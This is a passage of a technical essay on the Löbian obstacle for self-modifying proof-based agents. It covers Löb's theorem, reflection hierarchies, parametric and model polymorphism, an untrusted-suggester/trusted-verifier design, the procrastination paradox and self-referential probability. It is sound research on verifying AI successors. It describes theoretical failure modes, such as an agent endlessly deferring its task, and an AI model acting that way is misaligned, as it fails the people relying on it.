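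### The parent's argument, line by line

A parent machine has the job of keeping a town below a dam from flooding, and it can build a successor to set the dam's gates. An action is *safe* if it either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. Both machines take an action only after proving in the theory T that it is safe. Building the successor is itself an action, so the parent must prove that this is safe too. Its argument has three lines:

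1. ∀a (the successor takes a → □(a is safe)).
2. ∀a (□(a is safe) → a is safe).
3. ∀a (the successor takes a → a is safe).

The parent establishes the first line by inspecting the successor's program. The gates move only after a valid proof has passed a checker, so every action the successor takes is one that T proves safe. To see this, the parent needs to understand how the checker controls the gates, but it doesn't need to predict which proofs the successor will find or which gates it will open.

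The second line, which we call the *soundness step*, applies the soundness schema to claims about safety. It lets the parent infer a fact about the town from the existence of a proof. The third line follows from the other two. If the successor never finds a proof, it does nothing, so the result is always either the goal or no change, and the parent may build the successor.

If the successor had already proved that closing the third gate is safe, it could send the proof to the parent, which could check it and accept the conclusion without having to trust the successor. But the parent has to decide before the successor has found any proof, so it must endorse every judgement that the successor might later make. Nik Weaver emphasises this difference in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), and suggests avoiding the harder case by having the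 successor only look for proofs, while the parent checks them and operates the gates. For a machine that rewrites itself, the equivalent is a ban on rewriting certain parts of its code. Since checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, this division of work could achieve a lot. But the parent has to keep working for as long as the successor does, so it can never hand over the job.

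### An untrusted suggester and a trusted checker

A useful successor will often find its proofs by methods that the parent cannot follow. Fallenstein and Soares address this by splitting the agent into two parts. The *suggester*, which can be arbitrarily clever and opaque, proposes an action together with a proof after each observation. The *verifier* is a simple program that checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. If the proof is faulty or the suggester produces nothing, the agent takes a fallback action that its designers chose in advance, such as doing nothing.

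In this version, expected utility replaces the all-or-nothing goal. The proof has to establish that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)),

where o is the observation, a is the proposed action and f(o) is the fallback. The agent needs a definition of EU that it can use in proofs, but it never has to calculate its value. As long as everything T proves is true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback, even with a terrible suggester. A suggester that produced strings of symbols at random would almost never get an action approved, and any action that did get through would still be at least as good as the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares link this to an aim stated by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a machine that was probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. The verifier takes care of the second half, and the designers hope that the suggester will take care of the first.

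The division also partly answers Hibbard, because the suggester can be produced by statistical learning. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with each modification, and argues that progress in large language models and software verification makes this idea worth revisiting. A language model could write such proofs without anyone having to trust the model.

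The engineers who build the first agent can argue informally that it is safe because it takes either the fallback action or one that T proves is at least as good, and they believe what T proves. The agent should be able to use the same argument about a successor of the same design.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem applies to Peano arithmetic and to stronger theories of the same kind:

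If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof needs three facts about provability.

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone who has a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can join them to make a proof of ψ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact again, with the reasoning carried out inside T.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to its own provability. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if the sentence with code x is provable, then φ", supplies one for which T proves

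L ↔ (□L → φ).

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by the first fact.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by the second fact.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by the second fact again.
5. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. L, from line 7 and the construction of L.
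9. □L, from line 8 by the first fact.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7. Without it, T can get only as far as "if L is provable, so is φ", which is harmless. The assumption lets T go from □φ to φ, and so prove "if L is provable, then φ". That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, then that L is provable, and then φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1. The claim □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that T is consistent, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

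Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. Henkin asked whether T proves H. It does, by Löb's theorem, because the equivalence implies □H → H. Gödel's sentence, by contrast, cannot be proved in T if T is consistent.

### Where the parent gets stuck

One of the successor's possible actions is to open every gate at once, which would flood the town. If the parent could prove the soundness step, it could prove the instance of it for this action:

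□(opening every gate is safe) → opening every gate is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that opening every gate is safe, and likewise for every other action open to the successor. A parent that could prove the soundness step could therefore prove, before the successor had done any thinking, that all of the successor's possible actions are safe. If T proves only truths, it doesn't prove that all of them are safe, so it doesn't prove the soundness step. In the version with a fallback, T would have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback. Fallenstein and Soares observe that this would make the fallback the worst of all possible policies.

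Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. The parent can still prove the soundness step for any particular action it has already proved safe, but then it has done the successor's reasoning itself. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

T does not prove that the successor will make a mistake, so the parent has no grounds for suspecting it. But the proof that would justify building the successor is missing a step, and an agent that acts only on proof cannot build it without that step.

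The parent may be able to approve the faster copy without the soundness step if it can prove that the copy will do exactly what the parent would have done, only sooner. But extra speed is mainly useful for examining more proofs, and the copy may then act on some that the parent would never have reached. The parent needs the soundness step to approve those actions. In Fallenstein and Soares's formalism, leaving one's code alone is a choice like any other, equivalent to building an exact copy, so the agent cannot use the soundness step even to justify staying as it is.

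The first line guarantees that the successor will act only on valid proofs, and engineers who want nothing more can confirm this by inspecting the design. But a parent that relied on that line alone to build successors would be following a different rule from the one it started with. It would be acting on a proof that somebody will have a proof of safety, instead of on a proof of safety. Its own builder, reasoning by the same rule, would be one step further from a proof that the town is safe.

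Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, an earlier design, meets the obstacle twice. One part of its program deals with the environment while another searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it would earn more utility than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine cannot prove the consistency of a new Gödel machine that uses the same theory. It would also have to prove that the replacement is strictly better than staying as it is. If its theory were inconsistent, its verifier could accept a proof of anything, and its suggester might happen to propose the best possible action. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any alternative is strictly better.

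*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines which of the theorem's assumptions an agent could do without. The assumptions it lists are that sentences like L exist, that the box obeys its ordinary rules (which include the first two facts above), and that the third fact holds. It then proposes a logic in which not all of these hold and Löb's theorem cannot be derived. The logic is meant for agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs but do not always know whether they know something. This seems a reasonable way to model human belief, but it does not help an agent that acts on ordinary proofs. For provability in Peano arithmetic, the three facts follow from what a proof is, so a designer cannot drop them.

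### A chain of weaker theories

A stronger theory can prove what a weaker one cannot prove about itself. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. T₁ consists of T₀ together with the claim

∀n (□₀φ(n) → φ(n))

for every formula φ(n), where □₀ means provability in T₀. T₂ adds the same claims about provability in T₁, and T₃ adds them about T₂. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the whole numbers, so everything T₀ proves is true. The claims in T₁ are then true as well, and so on up.

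A parent that uses T₃ can prove the soundness step for a successor that uses T₂, because that step is one of T₃'s axioms. The phrase "for every action" includes the building of further agents, so the parent does not have to examine later generations separately. The successor can build an agent that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₀. The line stops there unless the last agent is willing to build one whose theory is weaker than Peano arithmetic. Three layers of soundness claims therefore allow three new generations. Fallenstein and Soares give an example in which an agent starts from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with seven layers on top, and can rewrite itself seven times.

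Even infinitely many layers do not let a line of successors continue forever. Let T_ω be the theory that contains all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent that uses T_ω can prove the soundness of any one of the finite theories, but not of T_ω itself. It therefore has to pick a finite number of layers for its successor, and each later generation has fewer. A parent with T_ω₊₁ could build a successor with T_ω, but this only postpones the choice by a generation. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the line eventually ends whatever ordinal it starts from, as it did in Alexander's ranking of knowers. Yudkowsky compared an agent's remaining layers to a telomere, the stretch of DNA at the end of a chromosome that shortens as cells divide.

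Whether the agents would run out of layers in practice depends on what uses one up. If only rewrites do, a trillion layers would last more than 31,000 years at one rewrite a second. But if keeping the same code counts as building a copy, the agent uses up a layer every time it justifies a decision in this way. At a million decisions a second, a trillion layers would last less than twelve days.

A more basic defect is that each generation knows less mathematics than the one before. *Goodstein sequences* show what it loses. Write a number in powers of 2, with the exponents also written in powers of 2, so that 4 becomes 2². Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Then write 26 in powers of 3, as 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, which gives 41. Going on in this way produces

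4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109, …

The numbers seem to grow without limit, but in 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The proof replaces the base with ω, so 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, and 60 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2. Changing the base doesn't affect these ordinals, and subtracting 1 always makes them smaller. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must reach 0. The sequence that starts from 4 takes so many steps that the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

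Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. For any particular starting number, it can prove that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. It can also prove that every starting number has such a proof. But to conclude that the sequence reaches 0 for every starting number, it would need one of the claims that T₁ adds. An agent that uses T₁ can therefore prove Goodstein's theorem, while its successor, which uses T₀, cannot.

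Few decisions about a dam depend on this theorem. But suppose that before installing a program, these agents must also prove that it will stop. Suppose the program computes the Goodstein sequence for whatever number a user later types in. The agents with T₃, T₂ and T₁ can all approve it, but the last agent, supposedly the product of three rounds of self-improvement, has to reject it.

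## Proof-based agents that trust their successors indefinitely

A chain of successively weaker theories has to end because the theories are numbered downwards. Marcello Herreshoff proposed numbering them upwards. Agent 0 builds agent 1, which builds agent 2, and so on, and agent n's theory contains the soundness claims for agent n + 1's theory. Every number has a next one, so no agent has to be the last.

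In the simplest version, the theory Nₙ consists of Peano arithmetic (PA for short) and the claims

□ₙ₊₁φ → φ

for every sentence φ, where □ₙ₊₁ means provability in Nₙ₊₁. This looks circular, since it explains each theory in terms of the next and never reaches one that stands on its own. But Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, wrote up a proof by Will Sawin and Benya Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

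Unfortunately, every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. Let E be the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent", and add E to PA as an axiom. The following argument uses nothing beyond PA + E:

1. By E, some Nₙ is consistent.
2. Nₙ proves that Nₙ₊₁ is consistent, because it has the soundness claim for 0 = 1 as an axiom. So Nₙ proves E.
3. Nₙ contains PA as well, so it proves everything that PA + E proves.
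4. Since Nₙ is consistent, PA + E is consistent.

PA + E proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore disproves E, and since PA proves only truths, no theory in the sequence is consistent. The post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* tries to build the endless sequence from truth predicates instead, and finds that this leads back to the same simple version.

### Herreshoff's condition

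Herreshoff's repair makes the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. The theory Hₙ consists of PA and the claims

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ),

where □ₙ₊₁ now means provability in Hₙ₊₁. Agent n can decode its own number and look. If ZF is consistent, no number codes a contradiction, so the check always succeeds and the agent gets every soundness claim for its successor's theory. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. Step 2 of the argument above needs the condition for an unspecified n, so the argument no longer works.

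The proof that the new theories are consistent begins inside ZF. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of Hₙ have no effect and Hₙ proves only what PA proves. Hₙ₋₁ is PA with one layer of soundness claims, Hₙ₋₂ has two layers, and H₀ has n. ZF proves that every such theory with finitely many layers is consistent. It therefore proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then H₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if H₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent.

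Suppose H₀ were inconsistent. ZF could prove this by checking the derivation of a contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZF is consistent, H₀ is too. H₁, H₂ and the rest are then also consistent, because each theory proves that the next is consistent. If Hₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Hₙ could prove that as well, and would itself be inconsistent.

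The drawback is that every Hₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. To show this, the proof adds "ZF is consistent" to every Hₙ as an axiom, which supplies the condition ψ(n) for all n at once. Each enlarged theory can then prove that the next one is consistent, because if the next one were inconsistent, Hₙ₊₁ would disprove the new axiom, and by the soundness claims the axiom would be false. The four-step argument again shows that all the enlarged theories are inconsistent, which means that every Hₙ disproves the added axiom.

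An agent using H₀ would expect a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF to find one eventually. This expectation is false if ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe. The agent could check any given number and confirm that it doesn't encode a contradiction, but would still conclude that some number does. That makes H₀ ω-inconsistent, like the theory of truth that Gorbow's answer to the knower paradox depends on.

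The logician Albert Visser had already found almost the same sequence. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) gives a version of Visser's proof and explains how far anyone could improve on it.

### Trusting less and staying truthful

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, kept the condition but reduced the trust. The theory Fₙ consists of PA and one extra axiom:

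ψ(n) → Fₙ₊₁ is consistent.

(Fallenstein's ψ refers to ZFC instead of ZF, which makes no difference here.) The earlier argument shows that all these theories are consistent. But this time their consistency makes the extra axiom true, so every Fₙ proves only truths. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had already shown that such sequences exist, in answer to a question from Haim Gaifman.

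If a successor's theory Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, any theorem it has of the form "every number passes this test" is true, provided the test is a finite calculation. If such a theorem were false, some number would fail the test. The calculation for that number would give a proof in Fₙ₊₁ that it fails, so Fₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", which means that the world still exists at every time t. This goal has the required form if a computer could in principle work out whether the world has survived up to any given time.

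Each theory in the sequence is slightly weaker than the one before, since Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Fₙ₊₁ itself cannot prove. But the loss need not become serious. Logicians measure the strength of theories by ordinals, which cannot decrease forever, so from some generation onwards all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that all the theories in the sequence have the same ordinal as PA.

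A hospital robot might have a more complicated goal, that for every patient who arrives there is a later time at which the robot treats them. A consistent theory can prove false theorems of this form. A theory is *1-consistent* if all its theorems of the form "for every x there is a y that passes this test" are true. It is *2-consistent* if all its theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that every z passes this test" are also true. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that a program can generate an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. They also proved that no program can do this for 2-consistency.

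The soundness schema for a theory implies that the theory is 2-consistent. Suppose a computable line of agents uses theories that each prove the whole schema for the next. If one of these theories were 2-consistent, the next would be too, because the first proves that it is, and so on up the line. Pakhomov and Walsh showed that no such sequence can exist, so every theory in the line proves something false. Choosing a better condition would therefore not have solved the problem behind Herreshoff's false theorem, since any design with endless full trust must use theories that prove falsehoods.

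Łełyk and Walsh found that sequences of theories too complicated for a program to generate can do better, and that the required complexity depends on how one describes the sequence in arithmetic. But machines that compute their successors' programs can only produce a computable line of successors. They could escape this limit if someone outside supplied new axioms along the way, but then the parent would also have to trust the supplier.

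### An unknown number of steps

In both sequences, each agent needs a theory different from its successor's. Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented in their 2013 paper, lets all the agents use the same theory. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works for many types of data, much as a single proof here works for many numbers.

Add to PA a constant κ, which stands for some whole number without the axioms fixing which. Call the new theory PAκ, let □ mean provability in it, and for every formula φ add the axiom

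□φ(κ) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ − 1)).

If the theory proves a formula φ about κ, and κ is not 0, then φ is true of κ − 1. The formula may also mention other numbers, such as the code of a program.

Let S(κ, v) mean that program v, along with every update it permits, behaves safely for κ updates. Suppose the parent, program p, installs an update v only if it has a proof of S(κ, v) in PAκ. It can then prove S(κ, p) about itself:

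1. If κ = 0, only p's own behaviour before any update matters, and its programmers can verify that directly.
2. If κ > 0, any update v that p installs comes with a proof of S(κ, v).
3. By the axiom, S(κ − 1, v) is true.
4. The update from p to v and the κ − 1 safe updates after it make κ in all, so S(κ, p) is true.

The parent has now proved about itself exactly what it requires of its successor. The successor can use the same theory and argument for the next generation without losing a layer.

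This would be worthless if PAκ proved falsehoods, as Herreshoff's theories do. A proof by induction shows that its theorems are true whichever whole number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, because they apply only when κ > 0, and the axioms of PA are true. Now assume that every theorem is true when κ stands for n, and let κ stand for n + 1 instead. The new axioms then mean that if φ(κ) is provable, φ(n) is true, which we have already assumed. So all the axioms are true for n + 1, and therefore all the theorems are too. By induction, the theorems are true for every value of κ, so the system is safe for any number of updates.

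The agent itself cannot draw this conclusion, although the programmers can. Applied to the sentence 0 = 1, the new axiom implies that PAκ is consistent if κ > 0. If the agent could replace κ by "every number" in its theorems, it could prove its own theory consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. For the same reason, it cannot prove that κ > 0. If it knows only that its successor has proved that a bridge will hold, it can conclude only that the bridge will hold if κ > 0. The method therefore suits goals that count steps and whose zero case someone can check directly. Some versions may have further drawbacks. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists a report by Fallenstein on "decreasing mathematical strength" in one formalisation.

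### The version built in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a related idea in software. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which allows general statements about functions and sets as well as about individual objects. They worked in HOL4, a program that helps people write proofs in this logic and checks them. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein worried that researchers who studied only the mathematics might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay.

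The construction uses the logic twice. The reasoning takes place in *outer HOL*, and *inner HOL* is a formal description of the same logic within it. Ramana Kumar and others had already proved in outer HOL that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models, where a model is a collection of sets that gives every symbol a meaning. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that constructs a model in which the symbols of a given statement mean the same as they do in outer HOL. If inner HOL proves the statement, the statement is true in that model, and therefore true in outer HOL. The main unexpected difficulty was that one HOL symbol can apply to many types of object, so the program has to give the right meaning to each use of the symbol in the statement.

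HOL cannot prove that such a model exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an uncountable size too large to reach from smaller sets by collecting all their subsets or by combining a smaller number of them. But if proofs in inner HOL may assume one such cardinal, outer HOL has to assume two, and if they may assume t, outer HOL has to assume t + 1.

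*Model polymorphism* turns this difference of one to advantage. Imagine an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let C(t) say that there are t of these cardinals, one inside another, and let Safe(t, v) say that version v and all the versions it permits behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof of

∀t (C(t) → Safe(t, v)).

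From the existence of such a proof, outer HOL can conclude that

∀t (C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)).

Suppose we want to show that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates, assuming C(t + 1). Its first update takes it to some version v that came with a proof, so v is safe for the remaining t updates. Trusting the proof uses up one cardinal, but there is also one fewer update left, so the number of cardinals still matches the number of updates. The original system therefore meets the requirement that it sets for its successors, and they can use the same argument. This still requires accepting C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar show how to justify that by assuming a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a much stronger assumption, though not an unusual one in set theory.

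They implemented the part that proves these trust principles in about 1,800 lines of code in the programming language ML, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. Given a suitable statement, the software produces the corresponding theorem automatically. They did not build the operating system. MIRI's next announced goal was to develop toy agents that reason this way.

An outside expert in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) thought Fallenstein and Kumar's system was the first to support an arbitrarily deep tower of such reasoning in a general-purpose logic. The expert also noted that they had apparently not written a proof checker that could run inside HOL, which a self-updating program would need. The expert warned that the approach might still fail at full scale for reasons that are hard to foresee.

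Simpler methods may be enough for much practical work. If every new version has to keep the replacement mechanism unchanged, engineers need to verify it only once. Milawa, an existing theorem prover, even accepts a replacement for its whole proof checker, such as a faster one, if someone proves that the new checker can prove only what the old one could. One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers thought it would be easier to use a long enough chain of weaker theories or to limit which components an agent may rewrite, but granted that MIRI reasonably found such options not fully satisfying.

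### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent has found a way to trust its successors forever. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein discovered that this can stop it from ever doing its job. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button. It does not matter when. At each step the agent can either press the button or do nothing, in which case it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It presses unless it can prove that doing nothing is just as good. It reasons as follows:

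1. Suppose I do nothing now.
2. At the next step, I will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later.
3. Whatever I prove then will be true.
4. Either way, someone will press the button, so I can do nothing now.

The agent therefore does nothing. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. This is called the *procrastination paradox*.

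Line 3 uses self-trust. An agent whose theory contains the soundness schema for itself can make the whole argument, though by Löb's theorem its theory is inconsistent anyway. The paradox also affects Herreshoff's agents, whose theories are consistent. Agent n checks that its number does not code a contradiction in ZF, obtains the soundness claims for Hₙ₊₁, and leaves the button to agent n + 1, which leaves it to agent n + 2. Each theory proves that someone will press the button. This does not lead to a contradiction because each theory also proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. The agent with that number would have no grounds for trusting its successor and would press the button itself, but in reality no such agent exists.

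An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot prove line 3, so it cannot justify doing nothing and presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares therefore say that the Löbian obstacle is what resolves the paradox in ZFC, and warn that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Theories that prove only truths also rule out endless delay. An agent puts off pressing the button only if its theory proves that someone will press it later, and if nobody ever does, all those theorems are false. Fallenstein's truthful sequence therefore cannot produce endless delay. Parametric polymorphism also prevents it. If the goal is that someone presses the button within κ steps, an agent can approve a delay only by proving that κ > 0, which it cannot do, so it presses at once. The drawback is that the agent will not wait even if it has ten minutes of more urgent work and a perfectly reliable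 successor.

The paradox also gives a short proof that no program can generate the 2-consistent sequence described earlier. Suppose one could, and that a line of agents used these theories. Each agent can search through all possible proofs, and presses the button only if there is no proof that a later one will. "Some later agent will press" then means that there is a later agent for which no number codes such a proof. 2-consistency guarantees that a statement this simple is true if it is proved, so each agent can establish line 3 about the next. Every agent therefore leaves the button alone, because its theory proves that a later agent will press it. Since no agent ever does, each theory has proved a false statement of this kind, so none of them is 2-consistent, which contradicts the assumption.

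Another way out is to change the goal. A plan to press the button at step one million and a plan never to press it are identical for nearly a million steps, yet one succeeds completely and the other fails completely. If later events count for less and less, plans that agree for long enough must have almost the same value. With weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on for rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the tenth step adds at most 1/1024. Fallenstein and Soares use this to bring a much wider range of goals within reach of the truthful sequence. To prove that a new action is at least as good as the fallback, it is enough to show, for all times T and T′, that

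A(T) + R(T) ≥ B(T′).

A(T) is the weighted reward from the new action up to time T, R(T) is the most weighted reward that could still come after T, and B(T′) is the fallback's weighted reward up to T′. If the rewards and weights are computable, each case is a finite calculation, so this is an "every number passes" claim, and agent n can trust agent n + 1 about claims of that kind.

This is a solution only if people's real goals are like that. A commenter on the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* thinks the right goals may well be, and asks whether there is any length of time such that a wonderful civilisation that lasted that long and then died would be almost as good as one that lasted forever. Anyone who answers no needs an agent that can pursue goals without discounting. According to the same discussion, agents that do press the button can be built, but they lack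 the trust in successors that made the project attractive.

### Four demands on a solution

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted more than a line of agents that never ends. Their 2013 paper made four demands:

- An agent's trust in its successors should never run out.
- Its general beliefs should fit its particular ones, so that if it knows it can prove a claim for each number, it believes the claim for all numbers.
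- It should keep its trust when it sees its own code.
- It should trust an exact copy of itself in the outside world as much as it trusts itself.

Herreshoff's sequence and parametric polymorphism let agents trust their successors indefinitely. Model polymorphism does too, if one accepts all the cardinals. Fallenstein's truthful sequence does so only for goals of the right form.

Weaver challenged the whole approach by demanding that an agent believe a general claim whenever it knows that it can prove every case. No consistent theory that contains PA can fully meet this demand. Take the claim that n does not code a contradiction in the theory itself. For each n, the theory proves this claim, either by checking n or, if n does code a contradiction, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. This argument can be formalized in PA, so the agent knows that it can prove every case. If it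 then believed the general claim, it would have proved its own consistency. Every repair therefore falls short, but Herreshoff's is worse in this respect than the others, because his agents believe that a general claim is false although they can confirm every case of it. Agents with a truthful theory only leave some general claims undecided.

Neither numbered sequence meets the demands about code and copies. Suppose two dam controllers from the same factory both have the number 5. Each could hand its dam over to a controller numbered 6, but not to the other controller numbered 5. Seeing its own code would not help either controller, because it would learn only that it uses a theory whose consistency it cannot prove.

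With parametric polymorphism, both controllers use PAκ, and each can treat the other exactly as it treats its own later self, but neither fully trusts the other. If one controller knows only that the other has proved its dam safe for κ days, it can conclude that the dam is safe for κ − 1 days, provided κ > 0. If it had found the proof itself, it could conclude that the dam is safe for all κ days. Two controllers that repeatedly exchanged such conclusions would lose a day of guaranteed safety each time, unless they also sent the proofs. Model polymorphism has a similar loss, with one more large cardinal to assume each time.

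## Trust based on probability

The designs so far all require proof, which is more than people require of themselves. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma last year will rely on it because they are very confident in their memory and judgement, without first proving that these are sound. A parent could likewise approve its successor if it were, say, 99.99% sure that the successor's conclusions are true. Löb's theorem is about provability, so it might not prevent an agent from trusting its successor in this way.

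But an agent that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities also faces a paradox. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S that is equivalent to "the agent gives S a probability below 0.3". Suppose that the agent obeys the laws of probability and always knows exactly what its probabilities are. Then it cannot consistently give S any probability. If it gives S a probability below 0.3, it knows that S is true and should give it probability 1. If it gives S a probability of 0.3 or more, it knows that S is false and should give it probability 0.

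### Is it rational to break the laws of probability?

In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie used such sentences to cast doubt on *probabilism*, the view that a rational agent's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. According to Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), Caie argued that the usual arguments for probabilism need modifying to cover these sentences, and that the modified arguments no longer support it.

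One of those arguments is about accuracy. An agent's score is the sum of the squared distances between its probabilities and the truth, where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. For ordinary sentences, if an agent's probabilities break the laws, some other probabilities that obey them would have scored better however things turned out. But the truth of S depends on the agent's own probability for it, and an agent that gives S exactly 0.3 makes it false. If that agent obeys the laws, it gives not-S 0.7 and scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, the best score a law-abiding agent can get. An agent that gives 0.3 to S and 1 to not-S scores 0.3² + 0² = 0.09. So the most accurate probabilities for S and not-S add up to 1.3.

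Another argument says that people who break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. With S, a bookmaker who knows an agent's probabilities can guarantee a loss for any agent. If the agent gives S a probability of 0.3 or more, S is false, and the bookmaker sells the agent a bet on S. If the agent gives S a lower probability, S is true, and the bookmaker buys a bet on S from the agent.

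Caie's most accurate agent also gives different probabilities to two sentences that it knows to be equivalent. It gives 0.3 to S, but it gives 0 to the claim "my probability for S is below 0.3", because that claim is false. If accuracy requires this, that seems as good a reason to doubt the measure of accuracy as to give up the laws of probability.

Campbell-Moore objects to banning sentences like S from the language, because a ban would also exclude ordinary remarks. Suppose a candidate called Smith says during a campaign, "I don't put much trust in anything the next prime minister says today." If Smith wins, the remark was about itself, although nobody could have known this from its wording. A ban that separates probabilities into levels, or treats them as operators, also makes it hard to say that Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something, because that involves generalising over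 all of Billy's beliefs.

Campbell-Moore's own answer keeps the laws of probability but rewords the rule about self-knowledge. The agent must be certain that its probability for φ is at least α only if the sentence "the probability of φ is at least α" is *true* under a truth predicate like the philosopher Saul Kripke's. In Kripke's theory, neither the liar sentence nor its negation counts as true. Similarly, some sentences about probability get only a range of values, such as everything from 0 to 1. "The probability of S is below 0.3" and its negation can both fail to count as true, so the rule does not apply and the contradiction disappears.

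This is a reasonable account of how to talk about probability, but it is less helpful to an agent that has to act, because a range from 0 to 1 gives it no number to multiply by a utility. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had made a related objection in a 2013 paper to theories that leave some sentences neither true nor false. In the excerpt published in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, they object that when such theories deal with self-reference, a great many properties of interest become undefined, not just a few contrived ones.

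### Knowing one's probabilities to within any margin

Christiano and colleagues kept the laws of probability and gave every sentence a definite number. What they gave up was exact self-knowledge. Their *reflection principle* says that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The P outside the quotation marks stands for the agent's actual probabilities, and the P inside them is the agent's symbol for those probabilities. An agent that assigns rain a probability of 0.62 is certain that this probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also between 0.6199 and 0.6201. But the principle does not require the agent to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.62.

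This is enough to deal with S. If P(S) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that it was above 0.3, and hence that S was false, so P(S) would be 0. If P(S) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain that S was true, so P(S) would be 1. That leaves P(S) = 0.3, which causes no contradiction. The agent is certain that P(S) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it doesn't know whether P(S) is below 0.3. It thinks there is a 30% chance that P(S) is slightly below 0.3, which would make S true, and a 70% chance that it is 0.3 or slightly above. An outsider who knew the exact value would know that S is false.

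The proof that such probabilities exist uses a fixed point, which can be illustrated with S alone. Suppose someone tells the agent that its probability for S is x, and the agent answers with a new probability. If x is below 0.3, the answer is 1, and if x is above 0.3, the answer is 0. If x is exactly 0.3, the agent may be unsure which side of 0.3 its probability is on, so any answer from 0 to 1 is acceptable. On a graph, the acceptable answers run along the top, drop vertically at 0.3 and continue along the bottom. The fixed point is at 0.3, where the vertical part crosses the diagonal on which the answer equals x. With exact self-knowledge, the vertical part would be missing and the graph would jump across the diagonal without touching it, so there would be no fixed point.

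The full proof treats all sentences together. An assignment of probabilities to every sentence is a point in a space with one dimension per sentence. An acceptable answer to an assignment P is any assignment that obeys the laws of probability, is certain of the background theory, and is certain of every correct claim of the form "P(φ) is between a and b". Three facts about these answers matter:

- Every assignment has at least one acceptable answer.
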